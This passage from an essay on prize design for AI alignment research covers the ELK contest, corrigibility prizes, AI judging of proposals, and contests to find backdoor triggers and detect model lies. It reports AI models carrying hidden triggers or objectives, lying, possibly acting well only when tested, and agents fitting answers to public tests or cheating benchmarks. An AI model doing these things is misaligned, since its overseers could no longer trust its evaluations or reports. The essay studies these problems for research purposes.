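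Paying by the unit does not suit interpretability tools well. Once the software is written, another copy costs almost nothing, so a sponsor has no factory to finance and little reason to pay per copy. A sponsor could pay for each month that a developer uses a tool, but developers could collect the subsidy by running it and ignoring the results. The target may also go out of date. OscarD warns that interpretability research could change direction within a year and make a prize for a particular approach much less relevant. A lump-sum prize for passing a stated test makes more sense for these tools than a commitment to buy copies.

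## Prizes for eliciting latent knowledge and other conceptual problems

A lump-sum prize needs a test that an entry can pass or fail. Several central problems in AI alignment have no such test, because researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like. Sponsors have offered prizes for these conceptual problems anyway. The clearest example of how such a prize can turn out is a 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when its trainers cannot check the answer.

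### The diamond in the vault

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the standard example. A diamond sits in a vault, and an AI operates complex controls that can spring traps on a robber. The owners watch through cameras, but the robber or the AI may tamper with the cameras, so the owners want to train the AI to tell them truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, analysed this kind of case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The AI has learned to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. To predict well, it probably has to work out what happens in the vault, including events off screen. The trainers add a second component, called the reporter, which answers questions by reading the AI's internal calculations. They train the reporter on cases where they know the right answer.

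Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers whenever people can see what happened. But if a robber takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. The trainers can't correct the false answer because they believe it too.

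A solution to ELK would be a training method that reliably produces the direct translator.

### Why a solution is easier to refute than to confirm

ARC does its research as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training method. The breaker then describes a possible world in which that method would produce a reporter that gives false answers.

Suppose the builder rewards simple reporters, hoping that honesty is simpler than imitation. The breaker replies that the AI's concepts may be so unlike ours that translating them takes a much longer set of rules than imitating a person does, so the reward favours the human simulator. If the builder penalises slow reporters instead, the breaker replies that an honest answer may require consulting much of the AI's enormous model of the world. Imitating a person requires only the smaller human model, so the human simulator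 is faster.

One counterexample shows that a method fails in the worst case, but the method may still be flawed if the breaker can't find one. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, whereas nobody has a complete list of the worlds an ELK method must handle. ARC's stated goal was a strategy "for which we can't think of any counterexample", so whether a strategy meets it depends on who is looking for counterexamples. A counterexample is also weak evidence of how a method would perform in ordinary use. ARC acknowledged that its worst cases may never come up in practice.

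A prize for a full solution would therefore have been very hard to award with confidence, so ARC offered to pay for something smaller.

### ARC's 2022 contest

According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry earned $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. The maximum was $50,000, for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to refute. ARC offered sums in between for other useful contributions, including proposals submitted with a new counterexample that refuted them.

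ARC kept discretion over the final decision and admitted that the rules were not fully precise. To make up for this, it invited people to send rough outlines and promised to try to tell them whether their ideas might qualify.

ARC first planned to judge entries until the end of January and warned that it might stop earlier or later depending on how many arrived. One reader replied that this made them hesitate, because the contest might close before they had finished. ARC later set the deadline at 15 February.

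The first round covered entries received before 14 January. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC reports that it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. ARC would also have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he was on its board.

By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. More than a quarter of the proposals won money, but none won the $50,000 prize.

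Karnofsky, who had almost no formal technical education but long experience of discussing AI safety, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem. The $15,000 would have been worth $500 to $750 an hour to him. The average proposal earned about $1,400, or $46 to $70 an hour if other entrants spent as long. Prizes of this size are a cheap way for a sponsor to get many people to think hard about a problem for a few days, but they would not pay for a year of research.

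### A rising bar with a flat payout

When several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample. New entries then had to answer that counterexample as well as all the earlier ones, so an idea that would have won $5,000 in the first week could win nothing a month later. Although the minimum prize stayed at $5,000, the payout effectively fell for anyone still working on an entry.

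Suppose each week's counterexamples rule out a fifth of the ideas a solver might come up with. A solver with a 30 percent chance of winning $5,000 at the start would have a 19 percent chance after two weeks and a 12 percent chance after four. Expected winnings drop from $1,500 to $960 and then to about $610. An entry that takes $1,000 worth of time stops being worthwhile after less than two weeks.

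To keep the offer equally attractive, the sponsor would have to raise the minimum prize by 25 percent a week, to about $12,200 after four weeks. Such a steep rise would normally encourage people to hold back finished work, but here anyone who waits a week has a one in five chance of losing the idea to a new counterexample. That risk exactly cancels the gain from a prize 25 percent larger. If the prize rises more slowly, solvers should submit immediately. A sponsor who publishes counterexamples can therefore raise the payout much faster than one who doesn't.

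ARC had good reasons for the rule. It learns little from a second copy of a broken idea, and a published counterexample saves other people from repeating the mistake. But an entry that survives ten counterexamples has passed a harder test than one that survives five, and is probably worth more to the sponsor. The growing reward in Ozment's bug auctions compensates testers for the easiest flaws being found first, but ARC's minimum prize did not compensate later entrants for the harder test.

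The effect on this contest was probably modest. ARC planned to release its summaries of proposals and their counterexamples only after the deadline, so the bar may have risen little while the contest was open. ARC could also pay much more than the minimum for an idea that was hard to break. The first 30 proposals earned an average of about $2,300 each, and the remaining 167 about $1,200. A rising bar would produce such a drop, but the drop may instead have occurred because the best-prepared people entered first.

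### What the contest produced

The contest did not solve ELK. ARC's *ELK prize results* groups the entries by strategy and gives counterexamples. One group of prizewinners proposed training the reporter to be useful to a second AI, which performs a task using the reporter's answers. A human simulator leaves out much of what the first AI knows, so the second AI should do worse with it than with a direct translator. A cruder version, which rewards the reporter for giving varied answers, fails because the reporter can answer at random. Another strategy fails because training could produce a scrambled version of the dishonest reporter that is still simpler than an honest one.

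ARC also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and it had more success with this than with finding new ideas. One early prizewinner, who had been on the discussion site LessWrong for about a month, wrote that the award made them want to try harder at ELK. Karnofsky did not expect the proposals to lead to substantive progress but felt able to criticise ARC's report in detail, which had been the goal. These few accounts don't show how many entrants stayed in the field.

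The contest also showed how hard it can be to divide credit for an idea. When the contest opened, ARC gave a total of $11,000 to four people for proposals they had already made. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one of the four estimated that they would have been half as likely to come up with the idea if they hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize.

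The figure comes from the Shapley value, which averages each person's contribution over every order in which the people could have joined. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first, because alone it would not have produced the proposal. If it comes second, it raises the chance of the proposal from 50 to 100 percent. The average of 0 and 50 is 25 percent. Viteri then won $10,000 in the first round for a separate proposal.

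ARC's work on ELK later moved towards mathematics. It published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about an open problem that it called central to its approach, and its 2026 contest concerns estimation, where entries are easier to score. The difficulty behind ELK remains. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) lists detecting deception among the safety problems where progress is hard to verify, because researchers must work out what a model believes and intends.

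### When the entries stopped coming

Before founding ARC, Christiano ran a broader contest with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev from 2017 to 2019. Their AI Alignment Prize was open to work on alignment in general. *AI alignment prize winners and next round* records that the organisers received far more good work than they had hoped and tripled the first payout from a planned $5,000 to $15,000, but the enthusiasm didn't last.

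| Round | Entries | Winners | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The organisers blamed a lack of prestige and how much of their own time the prize took. The figures give some support to the first explanation. By the last round the average entry earned more than five times as much as in the first, yet the number of entries had dropped by three quarters. But entrants couldn't know how few rivals they would have, so they may not have realised how good their chances were.

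The first round may also have collected ideas that people already had. Bug bounty programmes show a similar decline after launch. A sponsor who repeats a contest every few months may not leave enough time for new ideas to develop.

ARC offered more money, posed a single problem and explained it in a detailed report, and it attracted many more entries. We can't tell from the two contests which of these differences mattered most. In the discussion of OscarD's essay on AI safety prizes, Austin argues that people overestimate how much a large sum matters. Austin's example is that a blog's book review contest was better at finding good writers than large essay prizes from Open Philanthropy, a major funder, were at producing useful work.

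A large maximum can also mislead entrants about what they are likely to earn. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for work on two conceptual problems, but warned that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. The contest drew 118 submissions. Seven won $5,000 to $16,000 and five received $1,000. As with ELK, the organisers never paid the maximum. This protected them from overpaying for modest progress, but a solver who weighs the cost of a long project against the maximum will greatly overestimate the likely return.

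### Paying for work that already exists

A sponsor who can't define a solution in advance can pay for good work after it is done. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms manages, does this for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people stay in control of it and correct it.

Harms planned to give at least $200,000 in 2026, about half as ordinary grants and half as retroactive prizes. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) explains that prizes reward results the fund can already see and don't require researchers to apply. Excellent work can win more than once, possibly in later years, so a grant can get a project started and prizes can pay for it more fully if it turns out well.

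Harms (2026) reports in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* that the fund gave out $27,000 in July and another $48,000 at the end of September. About two dozen researchers shared the money, an average of roughly $3,000 each. The largest award described, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a method of constructing goals that accept updates. Harms hopes to award more than $60,000 in December.

The July prizes could not have caused the work they rewarded. Retroactive prizes increase research only if people expect future ones, so Harms wants them to become "regular, predictable, and large".

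Harms warns that the fund may not continue, and such doubt can greatly increase the prize needed to make a project worthwhile. Suppose a project costs $10,000 and has a 50 percent chance of producing work that the fund would reward. A researcher who is sure the fund will still exist would need a prize of $20,000 to break even on average. One who sees only a 60 percent chance of that would need about $33,000. The fund's current awards are too small to finance such a project in either case, although they could persuade someone who already has a salary or a grant to take it on.

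Researchers also have to predict one person's taste. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms describes being the fund's sole manager and new to grantmaking, and advises people not to take the exact amounts of the September prizes too seriously. Harms deliberately passed over several of the field's best-known thinkers, including Christiano, to support less established people. That is a reasonable use of a small budget, but it means the best work may not win a prize.

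Letting work win again in later years partly corrects for mistakes in judging. A theoretical paper may look unimportant until someone builds on it, and a second award can then reflect what judges have learned. The amount paid rises with the evidence for a result rather than with the time it took to produce. Changing the judges each year would make this more useful, since the same person may keep overlooking the same paper.

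### How well people and AI systems judge research

Every prize for conceptual work needs somebody to read the entries. If an expert whose time costs $150 an hour spent four hours on each of 197 proposals, judging would cost about $118,000, or 43 percent of what ARC paid in prizes. A sponsor who wants larger contests therefore has a reason to use AI for some of the judging.

Baig and colleagues tested whether AI models could do it. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt very confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

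Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Almost all the models, including some of the strongest at general tasks, scored within the range that guessing could produce. Because there were only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap.

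Poor judging also weakens the incentive to do good work. Suppose two people compete for $100,000 and the judge picks the better entry with probability a. Having the better entry instead of the worse one raises the chance of winning from 1 - a to a, which adds (2a - 1) × $100,000 to the expected prize. The table treats agreement with other researchers as if it were accuracy and ignores ties.

| Judge | Chance of picking the better entry | Value of having the better entry |
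|---|---|---|
| Researchers, on the 92 selected pairs | 77% | $54,000 |
| Researchers, strongly confident after discussion | 68% | $36,000 |
| Best AI model, on the 92 selected pairs | 60% | $20,000 |
| Researchers, before discussion | 53% | $6,000 |

With the AI judge, the prize would have to be 2.7 times as large to give entrants the same reason to improve their work as they would have if the researchers in the first row were judging. The last row is the most worrying for a sponsor, because a real contest can't discard the entries that judges disagree about. But it could copy the discussion stage and split the money when the judges still aren't confident. Some of the disagreements had simple causes, such as one researcher misreading a proposal.

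Models may be even worse at judging contests than their overall score suggests, because all the entries to a contest address the same problem and models may find such proposals harder to compare. Fable 5 judged 69 percent of 74 pairs correctly when the two proposals answered different questions. If those pairs were among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, although 18 pairs are too few to measure this weakness well. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models compare proposals for the same question mainly by how closely each one answers it.

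The test may also have given the researchers and the model too little time. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that the model did very little reasoning and could not search the web. A serious judge would take longer, and both might do better with more time.

AI does much better when it can run experiments and see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models designed experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human experts with less than half the computing power, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. A sponsor could therefore have a model test an entry's claims and have people decide whether the idea matters.

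Training models on past decisions might also help. In management research, models trained on journals' publication decisions sorted research pitches by quality more accurately than panels of editors did. But alignment contests have produced only a few hundred judged entries, and a model trained on them would learn the judges' mistakes along with their preferences.

### A very large prize for solving alignment

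OscarD considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", payable when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high confidence that someone has done it. The sponsor would not need to choose a method or write a technical definition of success.

The sponsor could also invest the money until it awards the prize. OscarD thinks high returns could easily make paying later more than twice as good as making grants now, and that more advanced AI could eventually help judge entries. The gain from investing is partly offset if solvers have to borrow or raise money for years of work, since they will want a larger prize to cover the cost. The help with judging depends on AI becoming much better at evaluating research than current models are.

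A famous prize could attract talented people from outside AI safety. Austin suggests an annual "Nobel prize for AI safety", in which the honour would matter more than the cash. Chris Leong replies that money can help create prestige where none exists. The staff of AI companies could also endow a prize awarded by independent judges. OscarD thinks recipients would worry less about accepting such a prize than about taking money directly from the staff.

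OscarD nevertheless doubts that one huge prize is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps. Dividing a billion dollars among the contributors would be far harder than giving Viteri a quarter of a small award. Teams would also have a strong reason to keep useful results secret until the prize was awarded. Regular prizes for the best papers would avoid this but would take much more of the judges' time. OscarD suggests limiting these prizes to work done outside the leading AI companies, where the money would motivate people more.

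The panel's membership can also put people off. When sponsors offered large sums for alignment work in an earlier contest, critics warned that subjective rules and judges from a small circle of safety researchers would look suspicious to established scientists. A broader panel would help, but its members might find it harder to agree. Entrants could also learn what the judges like and write proposals that impress them without being good.

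Suppose the panel has ten members. A real solution has a 90 percent chance of convincing each member, and a flawed one has a 30 percent chance. The panel receives 200 flawed entries, about as many as ARC received in total.

| Votes needed | Chance that a real solution wins | Chance that at least one flawed entry passes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 27% |
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 3% |
| 10 of 10 | 35% | 0.1% |

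Requiring a unanimous vote almost rules out a false winner, but it also rejects a real solution about two thirds of the time. Solvers who expect this will treat a billion-dollar prize as worth about $350 million. Requiring nine of the ten votes seems a better compromise here. However, the calculation assumes that judges make mistakes independently, which may not be true for ELK. If nobody has thought of the counterexample that breaks a method, all ten judges will miss it.

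The sponsor can reduce this risk by paying part of the prize when the panel accepts a solution and the rest only if the solution survives several years of criticism. Suppose an accepted solution has only a 10 percent chance of being sound, and critics find flaws in an unsound solution at an average rate of one a year. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the solution is sound rises to 23 percent after one year without a refutation, 69 percent after three and 94 percent after five.

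That evidence exists only if people keep looking for flaws, so the sponsor should set aside some of the money for anyone who finds one, as ARC did when it rewarded new counterexamples. The delay would be harmful if AI developers needed the solution soon. A company that had to decide after one year whether to rely on the method would be acting on a 23 percent chance that it works.

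## Prizes for interpretability and other measurable problems

A computer can score the entries for some alignment problems, so they don't need a panel of judges. Interpretability research, which explains what a neural network computes by studying its internals, includes both problems like these and problems that need human judgement. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, combined the two in a small puzzle contest with a first prize of $1,000. Entrants had to find which of eight features a model represented in an unusual way, a question with one right answer. They also had to explain that representation and train a model with a more interesting one, and the organisers had to use their own judgement to assess both of these tasks.

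### Tests that a stranger can run

Anyone can check an answer that the sponsor has planted or can work out by brute force. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes an interpretability benchmark with a private test set containing names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so memorising the public examples doesn't help.

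| Task | How to check an entry | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a random network's average output | Run the network on a huge number of inputs | Trained networks and rare behaviour |
| Find a planted trigger | Type it in and see whether the model changes | Bad behaviour that nobody planted |
| Detect lies in transcripts | Compare with labels the organisers hold | Misleading by omission |
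| Reduce a known failure, such as flattery | Run benchmarks the entrant hasn't seen | Failures that have no benchmark |

Sponsors have offered prizes for the first three tasks, and AI agents have already done well at the fourth.

### ARC's estimation contest

In June 2026 ARC, which had run the ELK contest, opened a contest with a numerical score. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) explains that an advanced AI system may behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested, so running it on more inputs may never reveal how it would act in an unusual situation. ARC wants "white-box" methods, which predict behaviour from a network's internals, to do better than "black-box" methods, which only observe its outputs.

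The contest starts with a much simpler case, a network with eight layers of 256 units. Each unit adds up the previous layer's outputs, multiplied by random weights, and replaces a negative total with zero. Entrants write a program that receives the weights and estimates each final unit's average output over random inputs. They may use any method, including sampling (running the network on many inputs and averaging the outputs).

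AIcrowd, the platform that hosts the contest, scores each network as

mean squared error × max(0.5, computation used / computation allowed)

and averages the results. Lower scores are better. Someone who relies on plain sampling can halve the error by doubling the number of inputs, but this also doubles the computation, so the score stays the same. Below half the budget the second factor stops falling, and using fewer inputs only makes the score worse. To beat plain sampling, an entrant has to get more accuracy from each operation.

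The organisers kept the option of changing the task between rounds, and used it twice.

| Round | Network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from late May | 256 wide, 8 layers | None |
| Phase 1, 18 June to 31 July | 256 wide, 32 layers | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 wide, 16 layers | $100,000 |

ARC originally promised at least $100,000 in total. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) added $50,000 when it made the network four times deeper.

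The second change corrected a mismatch between the score and ARC's purpose. Sampling methods had done best in Phase 1, so the organisers chose a wider and shallower network to help methods that calculate how signals spread from layer to layer (AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026)). Measurements by jamesrahenry, a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311 in Phase 1, suggest that this should work. In these tests, plain sampling and a standard formula were about equally accurate on the Phase 1 network, but on networks 1,024 units wide the formula was more accurate to a depth of about 48 layers.

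ARC changed the network so that its favoured methods could win. It wants these methods for behaviour too rare for sampling to find, and the average output of a random network is only a stand-in for that. The change was reasonable if it made the stand-in better, but entrants had to redo any work they had tuned to the old dimensions. Separate prizes for each phase limited the damage, because a good Phase 1 entry could win money whatever happened next.

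Even a perfect entry would leave most of ARC's programme unfinished, because the contest covers only estimation, and only for networks with no learned structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to watch a model during training, detect the structure it acquires, and use that structure to improve an estimator. The estimator would then predict something like the probability of catastrophic failure, and developers would train the model to lower that probability.

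### High scores without understanding

AIcrowd had not yet published the results on its hidden networks when Phase 1 closed. The public scores below come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), rescaled so that plain sampling scores 100.

| Entry | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Team Puffi's formula-based method | 256 |
| Plain sampling | 100 |
| Team Puffi's main method, based on sampling | 14 |
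| Leading entry after the final rescore | 2.9 |
| Two entries that AIcrowd removed | 0.2 and 0.01 |

Team Puffi's formula-based method is the kind of work ARC most wants. In a matched test, it cut the error of ARC's earlier approach by 77 percent. But it scored 18 times worse than the same team's sampling method, so a prize based only on score would have given the team no reason to develop it.

The leading entry did about five times better than the best known sampling designs should be able to do with the same resources, but its author had not explained how. The two removed entries did better still. Before AIcrowd removed them, other entrants had concluded that no legitimate method could be so accurate. AIcrowd did not publicly explain how the two entries worked.

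Some entrants couldn't fully explain their own results. Several teams found that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 made the score roughly three times better, but nobody could derive that number. Another team submitted an estimator built around a learned component that used 61 percent of its computation, then found that the component had no real effect on the answer.

Entrants could also exploit the measuring system. ARC had warned that its operation counter was "definitely hackable". One entrant found that the counter did not count the additions in one type of calculation, which roughly doubled the budget. The entrant reported the bug and declared their own top score invalid. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, another entrant, marius_binner, pointed out that one entry's computation varied across the 50 public networks but was identical on all 50 private ones, which could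 mean that the entry was detecting the public networks. For Phase 2 the organisers banned all calculation outside the counter and cut each team's daily submissions from 50 to 10.

The strongest protection is for each team to choose one final entry, which the organisers then run on networks nobody has seen. This catches entries fitted to the public examples, but it can't distinguish a deep idea from a constant that happens to work on new networks too.

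The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set aside a fifth of the money in each phase for the entry that most improves its understanding. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC will probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the new ideas that made the largest difference. A method that few people can follow is unlikely to win this part of the money, however well it scores.

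The $10,000 available for this in Phase 1, plus smaller awards for helping other entrants, seems to have bought a lot. Twenty participants published their findings. One proved that a popular way of choosing sample inputs is within 0.023 percent of the best possible in its class, so further work on that class can barely improve on it. But most high-scoring entries remained undocumented. A sponsor who mainly wants ideas could require a write-up for every prize or, unlike ARC, pay most of the money for explanations.

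### The hidden-trigger contest

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged people to find hidden triggers in language models. Each model behaved normally until a particular kind of prompt made it act very differently. The prize pool was $50,000, according to OscarD.

Jane Street's puzzle challenge had a small warm-up model and three large ones with 671 billion parameters each. Entrants could download the models or use a website to question them and see their internal activity. tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the company's account of the results.

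| Model | People who found the trigger |
|---|---|
| Warm-up | About 15 |
| Large model 1 | 3 |
| Large model 2 | None in full |
| Large model 3 | None in full |

Entrants tried both black-box and white-box methods. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (zxsimon) first used an automated assistant to send the models a wide range of prompts, which didn't work. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* (saladino93) also failed with prompts and internal activity, but succeeded on some of the models with other white-box methods. The warm-up model was a modified version of a public one, so entrants could compare the two to see what had changed. A sponsor who wants to test more general methods should remove this shortcut, because nobody auditing a new model will have an unmodified copy to compare it with.

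The discovery of a planted trigger can be hard to verify because strange behaviour can have other causes. In Jane Street's challenge, the warm-up trigger was supposed to be the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reported in March that all the models had been solved, but Jane Street later said nobody had fully identified the triggers in two of them. A sponsor can reduce such disputes by stating exactly what the triggered model will do and checking before launch that similar prompts don't have the same effect.

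Using several models also gave Jane Street better evidence about difficulty than a single problem would have. If it had released only the third large model, it would have learned that nobody succeeded, but not whether anyone had come close. Jane Street admits in *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* that it got the difficulty of an earlier puzzle right "mostly by luck".

These tests can be expensive to build. The organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time to train the triggers into the large models. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that would cost $50,000, as much as the whole prize pool.

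### Contests to detect lying

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funds research into deception by AI models. Its *AI Interpretability* describes a contest between red teams and blue teams to test whether interpretability tools can reveal deceptive behaviour. The blue teams don't know in advance what they are looking for, which makes the task harder than finding a behaviour that has already been described.

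Schmidt Sciences also funded Aletheia's Quest, a month-long contest in July 2026 to build lie detectors. The organisers collected answers from several language models, many of them trained to lie, and teams had to pick out the lies. Only one of the two tracks allowed access to the models' internals. The prize pool was $50,000, with money for the top ten in each track if they beat the organisers' own detectors.

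EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, led for most of the contest (EleutherAI 2026). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its black-box detector scored 0.926 and its white-box detector scored 0.945. A rival overtook it in both tracks on the last day, scoring about 0.95 and 0.97. The final ranking would depend on data that the teams hadn't seen.

Access to model internals therefore added little, even though the contest was designed to encourage interpretability. One reason is that many of the lies were simple factual errors, such as giving the wrong capital for Wyoming, which a second AI model could catch by checking the facts. The organisers' own black-box detector had already scored 0.96 on one of the two datasets.

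EleutherAI then showed how misleading such scores can be. It chose 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave every question the same reply, that the model didn't know the answer. This was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. The identical replies should have given no clue to which were lies, yet three AI judges still scored between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge to guess what the other model knew. That would be little help against a model that knows more than its judge, which is the case that matters most for ELK.

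EleutherAI tested five white-box probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. Each worked well on some datasets, but on at least one other it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A sponsor should therefore test entries on several unfamiliar kinds of lie, and might base the payout on the worst result instead of the average.

### Prizes tied to one method

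Martian, an interpretability company, has offered $1 million in grants for promising work in the field and awards for finished work. It wants explanations that apply beyond the examples used to find them, help engineers, cover a model's behaviour completely and work on the largest models. It prefers studies of AI systems that write code, because researchers can run a program and inspect each step.

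Martian's four problems are goals without fixed conditions for winning. Martian says it will judge papers by how much progress they could make on these problems, so researchers have to predict its opinion, as they do with any panel. But the prize can remain useful if research fashions change.

A prize for better sparse autoencoders could have gone to excellent work that few people still wanted. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that people can understand each one. Leading AI companies trained versions with millions of features. Then, as Martian recounts, Google DeepMind found that they did worse than a simple probe on a safety-related task and gave them lower priority.

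Suppose there is a 30 percent chance each year that researchers abandon a method. If a prize for improving the method takes two years to win, there is only a 49 percent chance that anyone will still want the result. The sponsor could lower the payout each year, but it would usually be better to pay for the job the method is supposed to do. Martian similarly wants new methods to compete with simple alternatives, not only with other interpretability methods. ARC's contest and Aletheia's Quest both allowed that comparison, and the simpler approaches did better in both than many people had expected.

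### Did any of these payouts change over time?

The prizes from ARC, Martian, Jane Street and Schmidt Sciences offered the same amount for a given result regardless of when it arrived. ARC offered twice as much in Phase 2 as in Phase 1, but the network and the rules changed too, so comparing the phases can't show what effect the extra money had.

Aletheia's Quest came closest, with prizes for the leaders each week as well as at the end. The weekly prizes don't seem to have created much early competition. Thirty teams signed up, but only three entered anything in the first week and 19 in the whole month. EleutherAI suggests that some teams may have held back strong entries, though others may have needed more time. There was no similar contest without weekly prizes to compare it with, so the effect of those prizes is unknown.

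One smaller contest did have a rising payout. In *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, ArianVR offered $51,200 for finding a trigger hidden in one of seven small models and said that the prize "doubles every dawn" until 21 July. Since $51,200 is $100 doubled nine times, it is probably the final value. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* explains that the organisers published an encrypted commitment to the answer before launch, so they couldn't change the answer later.

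This schedule may be good publicity, but it is a poor way to get an answer quickly because it gives solvers a very strong reason to wait. If the first correct claim takes all the money, someone who finds the trigger four days before the end and claims it immediately gets only a sixteenth of the final prize. Waiting a day increases their expected winnings if the chance that somebody else will claim first is below 50 percent.

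These contests are therefore useful evidence about scoring rules, cheating and who enters, but they provide almost none about payout schedules.

### When AI agents do the work

AI agents already do much of the work in these contests. ARC encouraged entrants to use them, and in nearly all of the last Phase 1 reports, entrants disclosed that agents had run most of the experiments under human direction. The author of an 82-page report never opened a code editor. One team listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. After a second AI model checked GPT-5.5's work, another team found that GPT-5.5 had fitted its answers to the public test cases. In Aletheia's Quest, two EleutherAI researchers used agents to build and test about 290 detectors in a month.

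In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents with much less human direction. They chose ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared the results. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and never saw the test questions.

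The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark they hadn't been told about and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for reducing seven of the ten failures from 28 researchers who had published on them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

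The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method but couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of two points, the best of 150 tests of the same method will be about five points above the method's true score. Most of the 39 attempts that the researchers classed as cheating exploited this by rerunning the same method to get a better score.

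The test could also miss a moderate loss in a model's general abilities, though it rejected methods that clearly damaged them. On five of the ten failures, the winning method lowered the model's score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points and still passed.

Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the computers that train the models. If every entrant could run such a team and had an equal chance of winning, a $50,000 prize would attract about 50 teams. Together they would spend nearly as much as the prize is worth on similar searches. Extra teams might add little, since 98 percent of the agents' methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique.

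The sponsor would do better to spend the $960 itself, publish the result as the score to beat, and pay only for improvements on it, so that entrants earn nothing for repeating the agents' work. Suppose agents close 30 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The sponsor could then offer $1,000 for each further percentage point on a fresh test, and an entrant with a much better idea could earn tens of thousands of dollars. The sponsor should warn entrants that the starting score may rise as models improve.

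The cost of solving a formal problem can fall quickly. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes about a person-year of work at ARC on a conjecture that certain estimators can always beat sampling. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture as the researchers were about to publish. They now call the effort a strategic mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI would probably solve such a problem soon. At $150 an hour, a person-year costs roughly $270,000. A prize of that size would be far too large if a model could find the disproof for a small fraction of the cost.

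The remaining difficulty is deciding what to measure. ARC has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" estimator, and it wanted the conjecture as a precise substitute that would have given AI systems a target. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that agents have nothing to improve when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also found that improvements on a single benchmark didn't carry over to others.

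More of the prize money should therefore go to people who find a new failure and build a good test for it. Experts would have to judge whether the test measures something important, but agents could help check whether it is easy to cheat. Before paying in full, the sponsor could have five agents attack the test for a week, at a cost of about $3,400. If they found a way to score well without fixing the failure, the author could repair the test and try again.

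## Choosing a schedule for one alignment problem

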